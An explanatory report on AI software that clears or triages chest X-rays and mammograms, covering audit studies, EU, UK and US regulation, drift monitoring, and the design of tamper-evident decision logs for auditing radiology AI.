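Of 4,654 X-rays, 930 had the label, and auditing radiologists judged 36 of these abnormal. The paper reports a discrepancy rate of 0.77%, again dividing by all X-rays. The rate among labelled X-rays is 3.9%.

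The auditors considered none of the 36 discrepancies clinically significant. Ten involved long-standing bone changes, such as old rib fractures, and nine involved poor-quality images, which the study's strict definition counted as abnormal. Under a definition closer to the one the trusts' clinicians would use, 22 discrepancies remained.

| | Films cleared | Errors counted | Share of all films | Share of cleared films |
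|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues | 12,422 of 63,083 | 31 significant misses | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Smith and colleagues | 930 of 4,654 | 36 discrepancies of any kind | 0.77% | 3.9% |
| Smith and colleagues | 930 of 4,654 | No significant misses | 0% | 0% |

Finding no significant misses at the two trusts does not show that their software was safer than Annalise's. With no misses in 930 films, the true rate could still be as high as 0.32%. At a true rate of 0.25%, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no misses.

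At the trusts, too, a radiologist audited every labelled film, 99.3% of them within 24 hours, and one person did 84% of the audits. The paper's claim that removing 20% of X-rays reduces the workload is true for the hospitals' own reporting staff, but another radiologist still had to look at each film.

### Where regulators allow an unread "normal"

Companies can now sell software in the European Union that reports normal chest X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink's CE mark, the certificate that a device meets EU law, covers chest X-ray reports made without a doctor. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received a CE mark for "autonomous triage" in organised breast screening. The software may report clearly normal mammograms on its own, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination.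 Each country's guidelines still determine whether its screening programme may use the product this way.

Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, which is a different use from clearing mammograms alone. The article also says that the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight will apply to medical devices only from 2 August 2028.

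People disagree about what that duty will mean. Muñoz de la Parte, López Mintegi and colleagues, in *Validación y calibración de un sistema de inteligencia artificial*, take the Act to mean that AI cannot be the only reader, and they planned its use in the Basque screening programme accordingly. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, notes that "overseen" still has to be defined, and that the definition might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. Vara's approach could qualify if a monitoring system with staff behind it counts as oversight, but not if a person must look at each image.

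The UK's ban on unread reports still applied in England in August 2026, according to a copy of the Care Quality Commission's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* from that month. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) suggests that concerns would fade if a radiologist could sign off the automatic report under robust quality checks. Oxipit has a commercial interest in that view, and signing off would save little time if the radiologist had to study the film first.

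The UK rules may change. A national commission has recommended faster access to safe AI and continuous monitoring in real use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* says the government and the medicines and devices regulator will consider the proposals.

In the United States, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any product that leaves normal chest X-rays or mammograms unread. Companies there are focusing on software that drafts a report for a radiologist to check. Two such products have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, one from Aidoc (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*) and one from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not allow it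 to sell the device. A news article reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) said in June that the FDA had authorised none of these drafting tools and that radiology practices were using them in approved research studies.

Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reports that two American radiologists' organisations asked the FDA to delay any regulatory pathway for autonomous AI in radiology, including software that identifies normal examinations. The agency does not object to all autonomous diagnosis. The Next Web notes that in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result.

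### Undetected drift or tired readers

Much of the dispute over normal X-rays that no radiologist reads concerns drift, a gradual or sudden change in images or patients that makes the AI less accurate. Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, argued against fully autonomous reading in a December 2025 debate. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter said autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous, real-time methods for detecting drift, "which, frankly, do not exist currently". Gefter accepted that AI does well at the narrower task of identifying normal X-rays.

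Drift is hardest to notice among the films the AI confidently calls normal. If a radiologist reads every film, a run of missed nodules shows up as disagreements within days, but there are no such disagreements when nobody reads the cleared films. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found a distribution shift at NHS sites that required new thresholds.

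Suppose a breast screening programme screens 100,000 women a year, finds 620 cancers and lets the AI clear 57,000 examinations without a radiologist reading them. At the rate found in PRAIM, about 10 of the cleared women have a cancer that radiologists would have found. If a new mammography machine tripled these missed cancers to 30, the programme's yearly total would fall from 620 to 600. Nobody would notice the drop, because the total varies by about 25 from year to year by chance.

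Spot checks would not help much. If radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared examinations, the expected number of cancers in their sample would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a year. Monitoring the share of examinations that the AI clears is much quicker. An increase from 57% to 62% would be noticeable after about 1,000 examinations. But this would not detect a change if the AI started missing more cancers while clearing the same share as before.

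Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in mammography machines, the state of the software and daily performance signals. If a signal moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full human reading. The Next Web reports that it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. The system should catch an abrupt change, such as a new machine that shifts the scores. Vara's announcement includes no figures on how quickly or reliably it would detect the most important failure, a rise in missed cancers.

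Saurabh Jha, Gefter's opponent in the debate, compared a chest X-ray to a blood count. Pathologists do not recheck every white cell count that a machine produces, and Jha thinks radiologists should likewise control quality instead of confirming each film. One weakness of the comparison is that a laboratory can test its machine every day on samples with known values, whereas rerunning a fixed set of old X-rays through a hospital's AI would detect a fault in the software but not a change in the scanner or the patients.

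Human readers also miss a great deal, partly because they spend so much of their time on normal X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites a prospective study of 209,497 screening X-rays in which the AI's false-negative rate was 0.04%, compared with 8.6% for radiologists. In a Danish study, the AI had a sensitivity of 99.1% for abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the original clinical reports. At that rate, everyday reports miss more than a quarter of abnormal X-rays, so a human reading does not guarantee safety.

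The review rates the evidence as low in certainty, and its authors come from the Moscow centre that ran its largest prospective study. For that study of 575,549 X-rays, the review lists a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false positives. The review appears to count every film that the AI did not clear, 45% of the total, as abnormal, so the sensitivity means little. The error rate among cleared films is more useful. It was 0.09% (290 of 315,491), lower than the 0.25% in the NHS silent trial, though the two studies may have counted different errors.

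Comparing average error rates also doesn't show whether a radiologist would have caught the AI's mistake on an unread film, which is what matters for that film. PRAIM has the best evidence on this. Its radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged examinations. In the AI group, they spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on an untagged one. If those times held throughout the study and two radiologists read each examination, finding one cancer took about 126 hours of reading among the tagged examinations, compared with 2.6 hours among the rest.

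At that rate, radiologists would almost certainly do more good by spending the time on harder cases, if they really could. But AI may save less time than it appears to. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that replacing one of the two screen readers with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload in Norwegian breast centres. Radiologists take 30 to 60 seconds to read a screening mammogram, and most of their work is with other patients and tests.

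The figure of 126 hours per cancer also comes from software that was working as intended, whereas Gefter's objection is about software that no longer is. A programme could usually leave examinations tagged as normal unread, and temporarily return to reading them all after each new machine or software update. But at PRAIM's rate, radiologists would expect to find only about two cancers in 10,000 tagged examinations, so a full-reading period of that size would reveal a severe failure but could easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

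## What a decision log contains and what rules require

To monitor an AI for drift, a hospital needs a decision log, which records what the software did with every image, including those it declined. The software writes the first fields within a minute, the radiologist's viewer and report add more on the same day, and the diagnosis may be added weeks or years later.

### One deferred chest X-ray, field by field

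Take the adult with a cough whose film the AI left for a radiologist. Suppose the hospital uses the thresholds from the invented cost example, so the software reports "normal" below a probability of 0.01, reports "suspicious" above 0.8 and defers everything in between. A full entry might look like this, again with invented values:

| Field | Entry for this film | What an auditor can work out |
|---|---|---|
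| Case identifier | Code 7F3A, which only the hospital can match to a patient | Which later tests and diagnoses belong to the case |
| Examination and image identifiers | DICOM numbers for one frontal image | Whether the software analysed the right image |
| Scanner | Portable unit 2, scanner software 5.1 | Whether errors or refusals cluster on one machine or follow an upgrade |
| Processing times | Received 14:03:10, result sent 14:03:52 | Whether the result arrived before the radiologist's verdict |
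| Versions | Model 3.2, calibration 7, threshold set 12 | Which software and settings handled the film |
| Input checks | Passed (adult, frontal view, readable) | Whether the film was within the intended use |
| Raw score | 0.20 | Whether the model's output has shifted over time |
| Calibrated score | 0.06 | Whether stated probabilities match the observed frequency of disease |
| Thresholds | 0.01 and 0.80 | Whether the software followed its own rule |
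| Action | Deferred | Coverage, when added up over all films |
| Reason code | Low confidence | Whether the cause was the model, the image or a fault |
| Routing | General radiologist, ordinary priority | Whether the film reached the right reader, and how long it waited |
| Shown to the reader | "No answer on this film", without a score, opened 14:41:05 | Whether the AI could have influenced the reader |
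| Final report | Possible nodule, CT advised, signed 14:44:20 | Whether the reader found what the AI left open |
| Outcome | Biopsy on day 31 confirms lung cancer | Whether the final report was right |

The raw and calibrated scores need separate fields because they can go wrong separately. Here, calibration 7 divides the odds of disease by four, which turns a raw score of 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) into about 0.06 (odds of 1 to 16). If calibrated scores drop across the department while raw scores stay the same, the fault is in the calibration. If both drop, the model, the images or the patients have changed.

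The scanner's software version is easy to leave out of a decision log. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all examinations, although the AI itself had not changed. Staff solved the problem by setting a new threshold for the upgraded machines. If every log entry includes the scanner's software version, an auditor can see that the jump began with the upgrade.

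With the score and the thresholds on file, an auditor can also test a different rule on past cases. Suppose the hospital wants to clear more films by raising its "normal" threshold from 0.01 to 0.07. By applying the new threshold to past cases, the auditor would find that the software would have cleared film 7F3A, and would see in the outcome field that this patient had cancer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, proposes a similar core record for software that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided" about a text. That record contains an input identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final decision.

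The reason code should distinguish at least low confidence, an unsuitable image, a patient or view outside the intended use, and a processing failure. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, suggests another kind of refusal, in which the system could answer but isn't permitted to. In radiology, this might apply to a patient with a history of cancer, if hospital policy requires a person to read the image even when the AI would classify it as normal. Logging such a refusal as low confidence would be misleading.

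The log may need to record what the reader saw and decided at several points, with a time for each. Vara MG, for example, shows its warning only after the radiologist has called the examination unsuspicious. If the log keeps only the final verdict, a reviewer can't tell whether the radiologist spotted the cancer alone or changed their mind after the warning.

### Errors that incomplete logs hide

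If a hospital logs only the answers its software issues, it can't tell from the log how often the software defers, or whether it defers some groups of patients more often than others. Suppose the software clears 600 films with three errors in January, and does the same in June, but the department took 1,000 films in January and 1,500 in June. The log would show the same results for both months, even though coverage fell from 60% to 40% and radiologists had to read 900 films instead of 400.

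If a log doesn't separate technical rejections from abstentions, staff may fix the wrong problem. Suppose 80 of January's 400 unanswered films were technical rejections, and 60 of those came from one portable machine that mislabels the view. An engineer can correct the label if the log includes reason codes. Otherwise, a manager may conclude that the model is too cautious and loosen the threshold, which would release more errors and still leave the 80 films unanswered. If rejected films aren't logged at all, nobody can find cases like the Royal College's example of a child with a brain haemorrhage whose scan the AI never assessed.

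Hidden scores matter most when a deferred case ends badly, because an auditor needs them to tell whether the radiologist missed a useful warning. Suppose a radiologist reads a deferred film as normal and the patient turns out to have cancer. If the hidden score was 0.75, it would have been a useful warning, but it wasn't shown because it fell below the upper threshold of 0.8. If the score was 0.02, showing it would probably have made the radiologist even less suspicious.

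### How to make entries trustworthy

After a missed cancer, the software company, the hospital and the radiologist may each have a reason to want the log changed. The first protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. Staff correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the earlier one. The biopsy result for film 7F3A would also be added as a new entry, with the same case code.

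Someone with full control of the computer could still edit the stored file. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, its digest. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same digest. Each log entry includes the digest of the entry before it, as in these two, with invented and shortened digests:

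| | Entry 4817 | Entry 4818 |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the previous entry | c91e… | a7e2… |
| Time | 14:03:52 | 14:03:53 |
| Content | Film 7F3A, score 0.06, deferred, low confidence | Film 7F3A, sent to general radiologist |
| Digest of this entry | a7e2… | 3d0b… |

Suppose that after the biopsy somebody changes "deferred" to "suspicious" in entry 4817 to make the software look better. The digest of the altered entry might now be 58f1…, which doesn't match the a7e2… recorded in entry 4818. To hide the change, the forger would have to rewrite entry 4818 and every entry after it.

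An administrator could rewrite the chain, since recomputing a year of digests takes a computer very little time. The hospital can detect this by sending the latest digest every night to an outside body, such as another hospital, because a rewritten chain would not match the digest held there. The outside copy would also reveal that someone had deleted the most recent entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

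Mastari adds that everyone who recomputes the chain must convert each entry to characters in the same way, because "0.06" and "0.060" have different digests, and must have a trusted starting point. The proposal cites older work by Schneier and Kelsey on logs that protect earlier entries even after an intruder takes over the machine.

Hash chaining can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. The hospital can look for missing entries by comparing totals. If the picture archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays for the month and the log has 545 accepted, 430 deferred and 20 rejected, five X-rays are missing from the log. Either they never reached the AI or their log entries were lost.

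A log shows events in the right order only if the clocks behind it are accurate. Suppose an AI server's clock runs three minutes fast. The server sends a result at 14:40 but records 14:43, and the radiologist enters a verdict at 14:42. The radiologist had two minutes to see the result, but in the log they appear to have decided without it. IHE, an organisation that publishes instructions for using health-data standards together, has a profile called Consistent Time for keeping the clocks of networked computers within about a second of one another.

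Access control limits who can read and write entries. The AI needs permission to add entries but not to read other patients' records, and a department manager might see totals without names. The log should also record who has read it, since it contains health data.

### What a log cannot prove

The log entry for film 7F3A shows that 3 minutes and 15 seconds passed between opening the film and signing the report. The radiologist may have studied the lungs for all of that time or spent most of it on the telephone. Taib and colleagues needed eye tracking to find that radiologists searched mammograms less actively when they had AI. If a hospital treats viewing time as proof of care, radiologists can leave images open for longer.

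Hash chaining shows that nobody has altered an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was accurate. If the software recorded the message "No answer on this film" as shown when the viewer had failed to display it, the chain would still be valid. Staff could check for such errors by occasionally comparing the log with what is on the screen.

A log also can't show what would have happened if the AI had answered. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians treated patients differently when the AI declined, so a radiologist's decision on a deferred film doesn't show what they would have decided if they had seen the AI's score.

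### Imaging and health-data standards

A hospital can use an existing format for some of these fields. A DICOM structured report is a file of coded statements that the archive stores with the images. It can hold findings, scores, references to the images, and the software's name and version. An abstention needs its own statement because the standard summary codes don't cover it.

Two IHE profiles deal with AI. AI Results covers how software should encode its findings in DICOM and how viewers should display them. AI Workflow for Imaging treats each analysis as a task that is scheduled, in progress, completed or cancelled. A technical rejection fits fairly well under "cancelled", which can carry a reason. But when the AI abstains, the analysis has still finished, so the task's status would presumably be "completed", the same as for an issued answer, and an auditor who counts completed tasks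 would overestimate coverage.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records over the web, has two relevant record types. AuditEvent covers who did what, when, and to which record, so it can log when the radiologist opened the film. Provenance covers where a piece of data came from, so it can link the score of 0.06 to model 3.2 and the original image. FHIR also lets a system send an observation without a value and give a reason. The standard reasons include "error" and "unsupported" but not low confidence, although a maker can add its own code for it.

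These standards split the entry for one film across several places. The score is in a DICOM file, the task status in the workflow system, the viewing time in an audit record and the biopsy result in the patient's record. An auditor can join them only if all four carry the same examination identifier.

ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard for AI logs, is nearly complete. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Its headings for events that trigger logging include outlier inputs, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift and human intervention. It has no heading for refusals. The maker chooses which events to log based on risk and must justify the choice in the technical documentation.

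VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, lists what the draft requires log entries to capture. Much of the list concerns errors, such as error codes, retries, fallback steps and escalation to a person. These fields clearly apply to a processing failure, but a maker could reasonably conclude that they don't apply when the software abstains because of low confidence, since it is then working as intended.

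A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18229-1* (May 2026), may cover refusals better. Its definition of an event includes "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". An examination that should have produced an answer but didn't would seem to qualify. The draft still leaves the maker to work out which events matter.

Both standards are late. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC promised the key standards for the EU AI Act by the end of 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. A standards catalogue lists mid-2027 as the European publication date for both.

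### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment, as most software that reads scans does. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to decision logs.

Article 12 requires makers to design high-risk systems that can automatically record events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. VDE explains that the logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, support the maker's monitoring after sale, and let the user monitor operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results. The maker of a medical imaging system therefore decides which fields to log.

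Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for chest X-rays.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, Article 19 requires makers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Hospitals have a matching duty under Article 26, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, and must also report serious incidents.

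Six months is too short a retention period for investigating most missed cancers. PRAIM needs two to three years of follow-up to count its interval cancers. A programme that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of the score or threshold by the time most women with these cancers were diagnosed. The draft prEN 18229-1 has a more sensible rule for irreversible harm, which requires keeping logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause.

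The words "under their control" could also leave the log divided between the maker and the hospital. When the software runs in the maker's cloud, the maker may hold the scores and thresholds while the hospital holds the reports and diagnoses. Each can meet its own duty without anyone having a complete entry. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to ask platform suppliers who is responsible for producing monitoring data when several companies are involved.

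None of these duties binds medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed their start date for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a hospital could buy a new copy of an old product in 2030 and the Act's logging rules would not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

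The same regulation could weaken the logging duties for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it may limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. If the Commission limited Article 12, hospitals would still have to keep logs, but makers might be less obliged to build software that produces them. The overall level of protection must not fall, which should prevent the most serious weakening. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

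### Rules in Britain and the United States

Since October 2024, British radiation rules have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. It lists each product's name, company and current version, and the years in which the hospital installed the product and that version. The inventory doesn't record individual cases, so if a hospital upgrades in June, you can't tell from the year alone which version handled an image from May.

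The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and their contractors to have audit controls that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data. The rule is mainly useful for finding out who opened a patient's file. It contains no list of AI events and no reference to scores, thresholds or model versions.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers explain how they will monitor performance after release. Refusal rates would be a natural measure to include, but FDA guidance doesn't bind makers by itself.

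| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Maker | Automatic recording of relevant events, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Maker | Design that allows effective human oversight, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Maker | Keeping its logs for at least six months, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months, from August 2028 |
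| British radiation rules | Hospital | An inventory of products and versions, already in force |
| HIPAA security rule | Hospital and contractors | Recording activity in systems with patient data, already in force |
| FDA guidance | Maker | Nothing binding |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to log a refusal. Article 12 provides the best legal argument for such a duty, because a sudden rise in refusals can be an early sign of a new risk, and a hospital can hardly monitor a system without knowing how often it declines to answer. A regulator might well accept that argument, but until one does, a maker can argue that a correct refusal is an ordinary event that creates no risk, and log only answers and errors.

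### Proposed designs and their costs

Mastari's design goes well beyond the law. It gives every refusal a type, records what triggered it and whether a person overrode it, and links all log entries by hash. Mastari acknowledges that European rules require neither typed refusals nor hash chaining. The proposal is conceptual and includes no patient data, and Mastari runs a company that developed the underlying specifications.

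Chandrasekaran tested a model, which chose the right one of its three answers for 82.6% of 44,597 test texts, but nobody measured whether the stored records helped an auditor find a fault. A better test of either design would be to plant known faults in a hospital's system, such as a wrong threshold or a mislabelled scanner, and count how many auditors found with and without the extra fields.

A text-only log takes little storage. At about 2 kilobytes per entry, 100,000 films a year take up 200 megabytes. Copying every image into the log, at roughly 10 megabytes each, would add a terabyte. The hospital already has the images in its archive, so the log needs only an identifier and a digest for each one. The hospital also needs to make sure that somebody keeps the old versions of the model, because otherwise nobody can rerun a disputed film.

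Logging can also slow the software down, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns. Mastari suggests that real-time systems, such as those that analyse surgical video, could write their entries slightly later or in batches. But a crash could then destroy the entries from just before it, which are probably the ones an investigator would most want. There is little reason to take that risk in radiology, where a chest X-ray result can be delayed by a second while the software saves its entry.

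Privacy is harder to protect, because replacing a patient's number with its digest doesn't reliably hide it. A British NHS number has ten digits, so a computer can calculate the digest of every possible number within seconds and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. Hospitals should also keep names and reports outside the hash chain, so they can delete a patient's details when the law requires it without breaking the chain. Radiologists have privacy interests too, because the log shows how fast they work and what mistakes they make.

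A maker with access to the thresholds and the counting rules can game the results. Suppose a contract pays the maker a bonus if coverage reaches 70%, and the software accepts 600 films of 1,000 and defers 400. The maker could relabel 150 of the deferred films as technically unsuitable and leave them out of the total. Coverage would then appear to be 70.6% (600 of 850), although radiologists would have just as many films to read. A hospital can prevent this by always including every film it took in the total and having someone outside the company check a sample of the rejected ones.

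An outsider who can submit images and see exact scores could also adjust an image little by little until it falls just below the "normal" threshold. Hiding the scores and thresholds from everyone would make this harder but would also prevent auditors from checking the system. It seems better to give auditors full access, limit it for others, and log each time somebody resubmits an image with small changes.

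## What records from working services have revealed

During a silent trial of Google's mammography software, recall rates at two London breast screening services showed within about two weeks that the AI's threshold was badly wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes the trial, which ran at 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The analysis covers 9,266 examinations, 73 of them from women with a cancer found at screening. The software gave a result of "recall" or "no recall" for every eligible examination, so it never abstained, but a threshold for deferring cases could go wrong in the same way.

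### An outdated threshold in London

The researchers had chosen a threshold for each service using examinations from around 2016. Diagnoses would take months to arrive, so they compared the AI's recall rate with the first human reader's. They wanted the AI's rate to be at most two percentage points higher than the rate at which the reader recalled women.

| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same weeks | AI, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
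|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought service 1 to the target. One reset was not enough at service 2, where the AI's recall rate was still 5.3 percentage points higher than the first reader's.

The AI still ranked the women as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for single breasts in both the old data and the trial. If every score rises a little, the women stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change, but more of them pass a fixed threshold. A service that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. The AUC also included only cancers known within three months, so it is of little use for measuring cancers that both the AI and the readers missed.

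The researchers suggest several causes for the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more specific over the eight years, and the mix of cases had changed.

The fault showed up quickly in recall rates because recalls are much more common than cancers. The two services together performed about 1,160 examinations a week. At the original threshold, the AI recalled about 138 women a week, compared with a target of about 78. Chance would move a weekly count of 78 by only about 17 either way. But a typical week had only about nine cancers, and the number could vary by chance from 4 to 15. If the AI had stopped detecting a third of them, the weekly count would have looked ordinary, and the AI's recall rate would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

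Drift that affects one group of women is even harder to detect. The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity in a group to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At the trial's cancer rate, finding that many would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations of women in that group.

### Log fields that expose a fault

The Royal College of Radiologists gives further examples of faults that monitoring can expose. In its hypothetical case of the child with a brain haemorrhage, the useful log fields are the input check, which would show a patient below the permitted age, and the reason code "outside intended use". With an alert on that code, staff could have learned within minutes that the AI had not assessed the scan. In this example, the department keeps using the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list.

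The College cites a 2022 warning from its American counterpart about an AI tool that missed a haemorrhage in a child. It also cites a finding that suitability for children is unclear for 41% of devices. A hospital can't set a reliable age check if the maker doesn't state an age range, so the College advises getting one in writing.

In another of the College's cases, the maker updated software that measures lung nodules on CT. Staff noticed that the results looked different and compared the two versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The model version field would show when the results changed, but staff could measure the effect only by running both versions on the same scans.

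The College's example of a pneumothorax audit is a protocol without results. The department first runs the AI in shadow mode and compares its output with the radiologists' reports. An expert reviews each disagreement, and the department counts the pneumothoraces that the AI found but the radiologists missed. It then repeats the audit with the AI's output visible to the radiologists. For this audit, the log must record the AI's output, whether the radiologist saw it, and the final report.

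The College suggests a targeted review if disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. That rise could easily be due to chance if each audit covered 100 films, but almost certainly not if each covered 500.

### Patients whose images the AI cannot process

Published failure rates can be very low because researchers have first removed the difficult images. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran four algorithms on 113,663 mammograms from two UK screening sites. The algorithms estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer after a normal mammogram. Under their agreements with the companies, the researchers could not say which result belonged to which product.

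| Algorithm | Mammograms that failed at first | Failure rate | AUC for future cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 1,121 | 0.99% | 0.72 |
| DL-2 | 16 | 0.01% | 0.70 |
| DL-3 | 2 | 0.00% | 0.65 |
| DL-4 | 337 | 0.30% | 0.68 |

The algorithm with the fewest failures was also the least accurate, so a low failure rate is a poor reason to choose a product. The researchers easily fixed some failures by changing or removing certain DICOM labels and running the images again. They excluded from the analysis the 1,042 mammograms that still lacked a full set of scores.

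The researchers had already excluded 17% of the original 136,901 mammograms. These included 17,082 with non-standard views and 1,202 from women with implants, which none of the four algorithms can process. Together they make up 13.4% of the original mammograms, more than ten times the highest failure rate in the table. A working service would have to count them as technical rejections.

In the London trial, the analysis similarly left out 1,612 of the 10,878 examinations the services recorded (14.8%), mainly through automatic checks for implants, missing or extra views, invalid files and other exclusions.

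A screening programme can still give women whose mammograms the AI rejects two human readers. These women are then no worse off, provided that the routing rule detects the rejection and sends their images on, but they don't benefit from any improvement the AI brings. They are also not a random group. The AI is designed to reject images from women with implants, and women with larger breasts may need more than the standard four images.

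Rejections also reduce the time saved. If AI replaced one of two readers for everyone, human readings would fall by 50%. In a simulation on the older UK data, the reduction was 46.4% because the AI could not process some examinations. If 14.8% of women kept two readers, the reduction would be about 43%.

### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

A department can look for drift in the AI's scores. Suppose it divides a normal month's scores into ten bands, each holding 10% of the films. If it takes 1,000 films a week, about 100 should fall into the top band. That count usually varies by about 20 either way, so 150 would be far outside the normal range. If the increase comes from one scanner, the images have probably changed. If it appears on all scanners on the day of a model update, the update is the likely cause. If radiologists also report more disease, the patients may be sicker.

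Refusal rates need the same breakdown, by scanner and by reason code. A rise in technical rejections suggests mislabelled or incomplete images, while a rise in low-confidence refusals suggests images unlike the model's training data. Neither rate will necessarily rise if the model makes mistakes with high confidence, as the liver model did when it outlined a spleen.

How often a tool disagrees with radiologists' reports is closer to a measure of accuracy, but calculating it requires turning the reports into labels. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language models to label the reports for 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. The models classified each report by whether its conclusion described bleeding inside the skull. The researchers compared these labels with the output of a triage tool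 from Viz.ai, which had flagged 4.9% of the scans.

Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, concentrating on those where the tool and the language models disagreed. In 14% of them, the radiologists couldn't tell from the conclusion whether there was a haemorrhage, sometimes because it said only that nothing had changed. In the clear reports, one of the best language models identified 85% of the haemorrhages but also incorrectly flagged a haemorrhage in 28% of the reports that described none. The models often mistook scalp bruises for bleeding inside the skull.

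The choice of language model used to label the reports affected how good the triage tool appeared to be. The correlation between the tool's output and the labels was 0.52 when GPT-4o alone produced the labels and 0.57 when they came from a majority vote of all nine models. A hospital that changed language models halfway through the year could mistake the difference for drift in the triage tool. Newer models would probably make fewer labeling errors, but they can't extract a clear answer from an ambiguous report.

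Radiologists in this study could see the tool's output when they dictated their reports. If any of them followed the output when it was wrong, the comparison counted those errors as agreement. The study also did not record how many scans the tool failed to process.

Comparisons of this kind can still identify a faulty combination of software and scanner. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, studied 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US practices, 13,569 of which Aidoc's software had flagged. The odds that a flag was false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners. If 20% of flags on other scanners were false, for example, about 64% would be false on Philips scanners. The estimate depends on a review of only 200 scans. According to Flanders and colleagues, all 200 came from the flagged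 group, so the review does not measure how many haemorrhages the software missed.

### Checking one model with five others

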